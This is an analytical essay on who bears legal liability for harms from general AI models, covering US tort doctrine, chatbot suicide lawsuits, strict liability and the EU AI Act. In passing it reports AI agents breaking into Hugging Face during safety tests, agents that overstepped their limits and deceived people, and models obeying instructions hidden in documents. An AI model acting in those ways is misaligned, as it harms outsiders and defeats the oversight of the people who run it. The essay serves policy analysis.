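The most reliable figures come from organisations that hold complete records. The Australian government knew whom it had billed. Anthropic could report that six of the 141,006 test runs it first reviewed had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. That search missed some transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, and a second search covered about 481 million transcripts to check for omissions. METR (2026), which investigated the Hugging Face case, found that OpenAI's records were missing a small fraction of the agents'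 activity. Only developers and deployers can supply most of the totals needed to calculate rates of harm, and they rarely publish them unless something has already gone wrong.

### Disasters too rare to count

With better reporting, records like these could show how often common harms happen, but they would still be nearly useless for estimating the chance of a rare disaster. In the four years that ChatGPT has been available, nobody has recorded a biological or chemical attack that killed a hundred people and was planned with help from a general model.

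If the chance of such an event were 1% a year, there would be a 96% chance of four years without one. At 10% a year, there would be a 66% chance. Four years without one are therefore only about one and a half times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher, although a legislator would want very different laws in the two cases. Even at 50% a year, there would be a 6% chance of four years without one.

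The calculation is also too generous, because it assumes that models were equally capable every year. The models of 2023 could not have broken into Hugging Face as those of 2026 did, so their clean record is poor evidence about current ones. Near misses are more informative. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived people, but none in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. Routine monitoring could have caught all 25.

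## How courts treat makers of products with many uses

Courts have to decide who pays for a harm even when nobody knows how common it is. In AI cases, they mostly apply rules they developed for other products. American law often holds the maker of something with many uses less responsible than the maker of the finished product, which is the opposite of holding makers more liable for more general products.

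### Sound parts in dangerous products

A company that sells switches or small engines may supply thousands of manufacturers and know little about what they build. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, covers such suppliers in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A Restatement summarises case law, and state courts can choose whether to adopt it. In the wording that The Florida Bar reproduces, a supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

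- The part was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 and its comment on substantial participation. Under that comment, a supplier participates substantially if it helps redesign the finished product to accept its part. Making the part to the buyer's specifications, or giving technical advice about it, is not enough.

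An opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit describes a lawsuit against Fuji over deaths that the claimants blamed on a generator. Fuji had made only the engine, and the trial court held that Fuji owed no duty to the people who died.

Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* points out that Section 5 also treats raw materials as components. If a builder mixes good sand into bad concrete and a wall collapses, the sand merchant isn't liable. Suppliers of bulk materials have a further defence when a victim claims not to have been warned. A chemical company that delivers by tanker can't show a label to every worker who later handles the product, so courts let it rely on an informed buyer to pass on the warning, if that reliance is reasonable.

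Applied to AI, section 5 would often give the same answer as a comparison of costs. The developer would be liable for the model that obeys instructions hidden in documents, because the model itself is defective. The model that misreads one hospital's triage codes is a sound part in a badly designed product, so the hospital or its integrator would be liable, unless the developer's engineers had helped design the triage assistant.

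Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar example in which a university carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a general model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable if the developer had no reason to expect carelessness. The developer of a narrow model can foresee most of the ways customers might misuse or degrade it, but the developer of a general model faces a vast range of possibilities and will find them harder to insure against. The California Supreme Court used a similar argument about insurance in 2012 when it refused to make suppliers of non-defective parts liable for other companies' products.

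The rule also protects makers of specialized parts. The maker of a valve for one type of machine gets the same protection if the valve is sound and the maker did not help design the machine. Suppliers of general parts benefit more because they seldom help with their customers' designs. The law firm Hodgson Russ notes that sellers of off-the-shelf parts frequently avoid liability for this reason.

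Courts would also find it much harder to decide whether a general model is sound. A court can compare a switch's performance with its rated voltage, but no specification covers everything a general model might do. If the model gives a seriously wrong medical answer once in a thousand conversations, the hospital could call that a defect, while the developer could reply that the model was fine for most purposes and the hospital chose an unsuitable one. Publishing error rates for particular uses could strengthen the developer's position and would also help the hospital choose.

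### Helping somebody else do wrong

Other rules apply when a customer deliberately uses a product to break the law. Four US Supreme Court decisions limit the supplier's responsibility in such cases.

| Case | What the defendants supplied | Outcome | Role of lawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sony v. Universal* (1984) | Video recorders that people used to copy television programmes | Sony was not liable for copyright infringement by its customers | Decisive |
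| *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) | Social media that the terrorist group ISIS used | The platforms had not aided an attack on an Istanbul nightclub | Indirect: ISIS got the same service as everybody else |
| *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) | Guns that some dealers sold illegally | Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided those sales | Partial: ordinary buyers wanted the same guns |
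| *Cox v. Sony* (2026) | Internet access that some subscribers used to share pirated music | Cox was not liable for failing to disconnect them | Important: the service was not tailored to infringement |

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the US Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law that protects sellers of goods with substantial lawful uses. Many people used Sony's video recorders to record a programme and watch it later, which the Court considered fair use, so Sony could sell the recorders even though it knew some buyers would infringe copyright. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court added that lawful uses don't protect a company that promotes its product for infringement.

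*Cox* strengthened this protection. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion because Cox kept serving customers whom the companies had repeatedly accused of piracy, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that this kind of copyright liability now requires either encouraging infringement or providing a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, but SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records that Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the majority's reasoning.

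The other two cases depended more on the defendants' conduct. *Taamneh* requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the platforms had only run their ordinary service. The Court took the same approach to guns. *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025), by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, quotes the Court's view that a merchant isn't liable merely for knowing that "in some fraction of cases misuse will occur".

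These decisions would help a developer whose coding agent has a million honest customers and a hundred who use it to break into networks, but they would help a company that built and advertised a narrow tool for stealing passwords much less. Under *Cox*, a supplier is more exposed to liability when its service is narrower, if the service's purpose is infringement.

But all four cases concern responsibility for somebody else's wrong, and none decided whether the defendant had designed its own product carelessly. *Smith & Wesson* also involved a federal statute that blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over criminal misuse, and AI developers have no such statute. *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, by the law firm Knobbe Martens, says *Cox* may have implications for generative AI. Those implications are clearest in copyright, and a developer could not use *Cox* to defeat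 an ordinary negligence claim by an injured patient.

### How a model differs from a valve

A developer that hosts its model keeps control of it, while a valve maker usually loses control of its product after selling it. Cox also had some control, since it could disconnect its customers, but the Court still declined to hold it liable for their infringement. Control matters more in negligence. Under Florida law, a company has a duty of care if its activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and it is in a position to control that risk. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of its control on release, so it is then much more like the valve maker.

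Developers also know unusually well how people could misuse their products, because they test for misuse and publish some of the results. Ramakrishnan rejects the view, which he attributes to the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, that only specific applications should create liability, never base models. He would still let judges dismiss some claims early, as they do when someone sues a car dealer for failing to check that a customer had a driving licence. Lawfare adds that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, so a developer that skipped tests all its competitors ran would have trouble defending itself.

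Using this knowledge against developers could discourage them from acquiring it. An accomplice has to know about the wrong, and a company that never investigates a danger can more easily deny knowing about it. Ramakrishnan fears that the threat of lawsuits will make developers less willing to look for and disclose new risks. He therefore concludes that liability must be combined with regulation that checks whether developers have looked for risks. This is a persuasive argument for preventive duties on developers, and it applies even if courts make no mistakes.

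The third difference is that an integrator doesn't write a chatbot's sentences, whereas an engineer who buys a valve decides when it opens. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, it may be unclear which company's decision caused this, and the victim's family would have to find out from documents that only the companies hold.

Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from behaviour this plainly wrong, without other evidence. Courts already allow that inference when, say, a barrel falls from a warehouse onto a passer-by. He wouldn't extend it to every bad outcome. If a lawyer researching AI liability asked a chatbot about suicide and later used the answer to kill himself, the answer alone would not prove the developer had been careless.

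He also identifies a gap in negligence law, which seldom covers purely financial or emotional losses. If the shop's chatbot defrauded a customer of £500, she might have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts recognise a duty to take care that AI agents don't do anything that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and AI summaries

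The first major American ruling to apply the component-parts rule to a language model concerned Character.AI, a companion app. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with its chatbots. His mother sued Character Technologies, which developed the model and ran the app, and Google, where the company's founders had worked on an earlier model called LaMDA.

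In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. At that stage the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The judge treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check ages, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. She also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, and she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech at that point.

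The claim against Google is more informative about general models. The judge held that the app's use of technology similar to what Google had published would not make Google a component supplier. But the mother also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and had supplied computing services the product could not have existed without. The judge found this enough to allege both a defective component and substantial participation. The judge compared this with an older case in which a company had designed car seats jointly with the carmaker but had not participated substantially.

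Treating computing services as participation in design stretches section 5 quite far, because a cloud company may rent the same chips to thousands of customers. The judge also let the mother proceed with her claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. The judge distinguished *Taamneh* because Google had allegedly adapted its services to Character Technologies' needs, and she thought that Google's internal research, as the mother described it, could show that Google knew about the danger. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes a statement in which Google denied making any part of the app.

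No jury tested these allegations. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to finalise their settlement or reopen the case. The defendants also settled four related cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Other judges can use the ruling's argument, but they aren't bound by it.

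In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine are suing the company both as the developer of the model and as the operator of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The parents also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and allege that the company released the chatbot over the objections of some of its safety researchers. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT was misused, as Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Misuse is usually a weak defence in product liability when the maker could foresee it, and OpenAI has itself estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning.

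The case has moved slowly. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge combined it with eleven others in February and paused all twelve until a trial judge was assigned. In June, The Volokh Conspiracy published the order and the motion behind it, which covers users aged 16 to 48, in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause a separate case about two deaths because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims.

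A German court has gone further in treating a model's words as the company's own. On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely described a publishing business as running subscription scams. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) explains that the judges treated the summary as new content attributable to Google, unlike a list of links. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers this theory of direct liability more unusual than the falsehood. According to Security Management, Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not final.

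Google both developed the model and operated the search page. The Munich court's reasoning depends on Google's role as operator, and how general the model was played no part in the decision. If a newspaper had published the same summary using a model it rented from Google, the reasoning would apply most naturally to the newspaper.

Character Technologies, OpenAI and, in the Munich case, Google all ran the products that the claimants complained about. None of these cases involved a hospital or shop that had bought a general model from an independent developer. Courts could therefore rule against all three companies without settling how to divide responsibility between a developer and a business that buys its model, which is the more common arrangement.

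### The six factors for abnormally dangerous activities

Victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness if courts classified frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and Justia's *CACI No. 460. Strict Liability for Ultrahazardous Activities* reproduces them.

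| Factor | How it applies to frontier models |
|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Disputed, because nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophe |
| Likelihood that any harm will be great | Strong for attacks on infrastructure, weak for everyday errors |
| Inability to remove the risk with reasonable care | Favours strict liability, since no developer can guarantee that its safeguards will hold |
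| Activity is not in common usage | Depends on whether the activity is using AI or training it |
| Unsuitable location | Nearly irrelevant, because a hosted model can do harm anywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Favours developers, because general models have so many useful applications |

Several of these factors favor the developer of a general model. Such a model does most of its harm through ordinary mistakes, so the typical harm is small, and its many uses make it common and valuable. A narrow model for designing viruses would do worse on all three counts. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting and nuclear waste, which remain seriously risky even when everyone is careful. The comparison fits a few dangerous abilities much better than it fits chatbots in general.

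Strict liability would also cover only the kind of harm that made the activity abnormally dangerous. If a court applied strict liability because of the risk of biological weapons, a patient harmed by wrong advice about a medicine would still have to rely on other law.

Ramakrishnan uses a medical example to explain why the value of an activity matters. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common drug. The answers are worth $3 million to them, the developer earns $100,000, and a few people use the information to hurt themselves, at an expected cost of $500,000. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $400,000 by letting the model answer, so it would make the model refuse, even though society gains from the answers. Under negligence, the developer could let the model answer if doing so was reasonable.

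Shavell and Weil would solve this problem by subsidising activities that benefit other people. But if the government gave the developer $10 million a year for general research, the developer would receive that money whether or not the model answered. Ramakrishnan replies that only a subsidy for this particular kind of answer would change the developer's decision, and that no legislature could set one for every use of a general model. His reply is convincing for everyday information, but much less so for abilities that few honest people need.

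### Whether AI is in common usage

Driving kills many people, but courts don't apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to it, partly because so many people drive. More than a billion people use AI, so a developer can make the same argument. Common usage used to be one of six factors, but under the Third Restatement it rules out this form of strict liability, however dangerous the activity.

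Weil replies that the relevant activity is training and deploying frontier models, which very few companies can afford to do. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm likewise defines the dangerous activity as development, training and release. The commentary to the Second Restatement supports this approach, since it treats making explosives as uncommon because few people do it, even though much construction depends on explosives.

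The Third Restatement's commentary, by contrast, treats a town's electricity lines as common because they reach most homes, even if a single company runs them. A chatbot on a billion people's phones is more like the electricity supply than a dynamite factory. Weil's argument is therefore considerably stronger in states that follow the older test, and it will weaken everywhere as more companies learn to build such models.

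Including release in the definition is also a problem because courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to sellers of dangerous products. In gun cases, they reason that the danger comes from improper use, not from the sale. This objection doesn't apply to training and internal testing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, no customer had misused anything. The company's own activity had harmed an outsider, much as blasting does when it throws rock. The doctrine probably fits such accidents best, although it usually covers physical harm, and stolen data may not qualify.

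Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should stop requiring an activity to be uncommon for strict liability to apply, and consider only its danger. He finds that only the United States restricts strict liability this way, and that courts interpret "common" so broadly that very few activities are clearly uncommon. His objection has particular force for AI, because a common activity can do more total damage than a rare one when more people are exposed to it.

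A legislature could drop the requirement by statute and limit strict liability to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that it could define those capabilities. A model that can attack a power grid on its own would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether a model should qualify if it can find flaws in sophisticated code, or only in simple code. Defenders need the same abilities to repair their systems. He argues that the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh the danger of releasing each model against the reasons for releasing it, which courts already do when they decide whether a developer was negligent.

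## How the EU combines duties for general models with duties for uses

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs, whereas courts weigh a model's dangers against its benefits after somebody has sued. Some of the Act's duties depend on what an AI system is for, and others on how general and capable the underlying model is.

### How a law about uses gained a layer for models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and attached heavy duties to a list of risky purposes. A general model fitted this scheme badly, because its developer could truthfully say it wasn't intended for any purpose on the list.

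In 2022 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, proposed extending duties such as risk management and accuracy standards to general models. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) objected that no developer can ensure that one model will be accurate and unbiased in every product built on it. He wanted developers that sell models for hiring, medicine or other high-risk purposes to hand over the model itself, so that the business making the decisions could test it and take full responsibility. This might suit a large bank, but a small clinic could do little with a model of 400 billion parameters. Engler also conceded that his plan would not prevent deliberate misuse and would probably make it slightly worse.

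ChatGPT came out three weeks after Engler's article. In December 2023, EU negotiators agreed on separate duties for general models. Engler's objection partly prevailed, since developers don't have to meet the high-risk standards for every possible use of a model.

### Duties that depend on the use

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose falls in one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in a listed area is not high-risk if it does only a minor task, such as sorting documents, and doesn't materially influence a decision. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so software that ranks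 job applicants would almost always be high-risk.

Most duties fall on the system's *provider*, which is usually the integrator. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security. It must then complete a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For most listed uses, the provider does this check itself.

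The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. Public bodies and some private ones must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using most listed systems.

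### Duties that depend on the model

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator
- tell integrators enough about the model's abilities and limitations for them to meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

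Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. This exemption is questionable because a hospital that downloads an open model needs to know the model's limitations as much as one that rents a closed model.

These duties are fairly light, and they don't increase as a model becomes more general. The heavier duties in Article 55 depend on capability. They apply to models with *systemic risk*, which Article 51 defines mainly by whether their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model against theft.

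The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that, exceptionally, the model doesn't present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects its argument, the developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

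Because the compute threshold is fixed, the presumption will fit the definition less well over time. The developer of an outdated model above the threshold may have a good argument for an exception. A more efficient model could match the best models while staying below the threshold, and the Commission would then have to identify it.

### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, compute, and kinds of input and output. The Commission must also consider how many tasks the model can do without more training, how readily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. This list is the closest the Act comes to treating generality as a matter of degree, but generality is only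 one of many factors.

Annex XIII also covers a model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of registered end-users also counts. Reach is a sensible criterion because the developer is more likely to be the party that can fix a flaw at the lowest cost when many deployers share it.

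The Commission could use these criteria for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which took about a third of $10^{25}$ operations to train. But people can download an open-weight model without registering with its developer, so the count of registered users could be far below the actual number of users.

### Changing a model

A business that changes a general model can become the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

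Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own records. This takes $6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{8} = 2.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Training the original model took $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, so the threshold is a third of that, $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, or 50,000 times what the hospital used. If the hospital doesn't know the original figure, it can set the threshold at a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk, or a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general model. A business that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the model has systemic risk.

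The rule rightly exempts the hospital, but it also exempts anyone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, because that takes very little compute. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, the test would be whether a change materially altered the model's risks. That test is better but harder to apply in advance.

The Act also needs a clear boundary between the model and the system around it, because different companies may be responsible for each. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the system but may have left the data embedded in the model.

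### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also takes on those duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a small employer in Lyon pastes 50 CVs into a public chatbot and asks for the best five. On a literal reading, the employer has given a general system a high-risk purpose and become its provider. It would then have to document and assess a chatbot whose workings it can't inspect. An employer that bought a tool built for hiring would have only a deployer's duties. This gives employers a good reason to buy one, but few small businesses are likely to realise that they have become providers.

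The original provider must help the new one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, spells out that this help includes documentation, information on known failure modes and technical access for testing. Authorities can fine a company that doesn't cooperate. But the original provider owes no help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer in Lyon could therefore owe the full set of duties while the chatbot's developer owes it no help, much as in Colorado.

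An integrator that builds a high-risk product on somebody else's model is better protected, because it and the model's developer must agree in writing on what information, access and assistance the developer will provide. The Digital Omnibus exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

### The four cases under the Act

| Case | Duties that depend on the use | Who has them | When they start |
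|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chat | Make clear that customers are talking to AI | Whoever built the chat product | August 2026 |
| Triage assistant | High-risk duties, because the Act lists emergency patient triage | Integrator as provider, hospital as deployer | December 2027 |
| Coding agent | Usually none of the high-risk duties | Nobody, unless the agent is a safety component of critical infrastructure | December 2027, if they apply |
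| Scan reader | High-risk duties, as a medical device that needs an outside check | Manufacturer as provider, hospital as deployer | August 2028 |

The developer of the broad model behind the shop chat, triage assistant and coding agent also has the duties in Article 53 and, if the model has systemic risk, Article 55. The developer of the scan reader's model has none of these duties because that model is too narrow.

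The two layers work well together for the triage assistant. If the model obeys instructions hidden in documents, the developer should find the flaw when testing the model, and the integrator should find it when testing the product's security. If the hospital codes urgent patients differently from the training data, the relevant duties fall on the integrator and the hospital. This division of duties largely matches the economic analysis of who can prevent each harm at the lowest cost.

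The hospital's supplier will have to deal with more than one regulator, though. The AI Office supervises the model, and a national authority supervises the triage product. If one company develops both the model and the system, the Digital Omnibus makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising both. Exceptions cover medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, and some systems used by public authorities and banks.

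The gap is largest for the coding agent. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most agents count as AI systems but aren't necessarily high-risk. It describes an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Neither running a shop nor writing software is a listed high-risk use. The paper also argues that, even for high-risk agents, the Act's requirements for accuracy, consistency and robustness are a poor test of whether an agent does its job.

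For most agents, protection therefore depends on the model's developer. The voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act, requires extensive precautions against misuse if the model has systemic risk. A software firm that builds its agent on a cheaper model below the systemic-risk level gets much less protection from either set of duties.

### Models that stay inside the company

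The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. That exemption is now the main issue in the first major dispute over model developers' duties, which concerns the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests in 2026.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models have systemic risk. Questions about the break-ins followed. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

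The European Commission may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, and it could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

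Lawyers quoted in October argued that the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. Their argument is strongest for a research model that the developer never meant to release. It is much weaker when a developer tests a model it already sells, because the test comes after the model's release. The Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development, and this requirement would have little effect if every internal activity were exempt.

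Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. One of the Act's recitals supports this, because it exempts a developer's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for the company's next product could easily be essential. But recitals only help to interpret the law, so a court may have to settle the question.

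### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for listed high-risk uses would have started. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks its changes in the text of the Act. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Most bans on particular practices |
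| August 2025 | Duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | AI Office's powers to enforce those duties; duty to tell people that they are talking to AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for making sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses |
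| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The delay covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes. The EU's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the authorities that would check compliance. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were also still in draft, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

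For now, the Act mostly regulates models, although it began as a law about uses. A frontier developer already faces information requests and possible fines, while a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has another year before its main duties begin. Applicants still have some protection under data protection and discrimination law. But the EU has delayed the part of the Act designed for narrow systems that make decisions about people, even though such systems have caused some of the worst recorded harms.

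A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before its deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. This exemption ends only if the design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A manufacturer could launch a scan reader in July 2028 and sell it unchanged for years. The exemption may also discourage improvements, because a major redesign would bring the full set of duties. It will probably help makers of narrow tools more than companies whose products depend on general models, because developers often replace those models.

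### A ban that considers both capability and use

The ban on non-consensual sexual images that started on 2 December 2026 differs from the rest of the Act. A company may not supply an AI system intended for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also may not supply a general image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images.

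This is a good way to divide responsibility for a general tool. The company that supplies it has to take precautions against a known danger but doesn't have to guarantee that nobody will get around them. A business that uses the same tool for advertising does nothing wrong, even if the supplier's safeguards are poor. The ban also depends directly on what the system can produce, rather than using compute or breadth as a proxy. Legislators could write similar rules for other specific dangers, but only those they can describe beforehand.

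### South Korea's two layers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also sets duties for both uses and models. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI in listed fields, including health care, hiring and lending, have duties such as risk management and human oversight. Separate safety duties apply to very capable systems trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products built on it, but not to businesses that only use those products. A hospital that buys a triage assistant would therefore have far fewer duties than in the EU.

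### Who compensates the victim

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it doesn't entitle injured people to compensation. A patient harmed by the triage assistant would have to seek compensation under national law, including the rules that implement the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026.

The directive treats software as a product, whether a company installs it on a computer or supplies it over the internet. It doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under one of its recitals, information isn't a product, so a developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong medical answer is only bad information, like an error in a newspaper. That argument would be much weaker for a triage assistant, because ranking patients safely is the product's whole purpose.

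If a defective component makes a product defective, the victim can sue the component's maker as well as the product's manufacturer. The component's maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. The developer would therefore probably be liable for the model that obeys hidden instructions, but not for the integrator's failure to account for the hospital's triage codes. American courts would probably reach a similar result under their component-parts rule. A hospital that only bought the assistant wouldn't be liable under the directive, though it could still be liable for medical negligence.

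A business that substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. A change counts as substantial if it creates or increases a danger, regardless of how much compute it took. Someone who removed a model's safeguards and sold the result could therefore be liable as its manufacturer, even if they would not count as the provider of a new model under the Commission's one-third rule.

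Delaying the high-risk duties also makes claims for compensation harder. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Until the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply, a victim can't rely on a breach of them, and must show a breach of medical device law or prove the defect in another way. The directive still lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively hard.

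A rejected job applicant cannot claim compensation under the directive, because it covers injury, damage to property and lost data, but not discrimination or lost income alone. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such claims easier. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

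### The argument over a new liability law

The test break-ins revived the issue, and in October 2026 the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over it in the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

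Kokalari's reply is a reasonable argument against more preventive duties, but it doesn't answer the demand for compensation, which the Act was never meant to provide. Her side isn't entirely united. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Axel Voss, another centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law.

The Socialists want the 2022 proposal back, while the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Reviving the 2022 proposal would do little about the test break-ins, because much of it depended on breaches of the AI Act, which may not apply to testing. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help either, because it compensates only people, not companies such as Hugging Face, and gives developers a defence if they never put the product on the market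 or into service.

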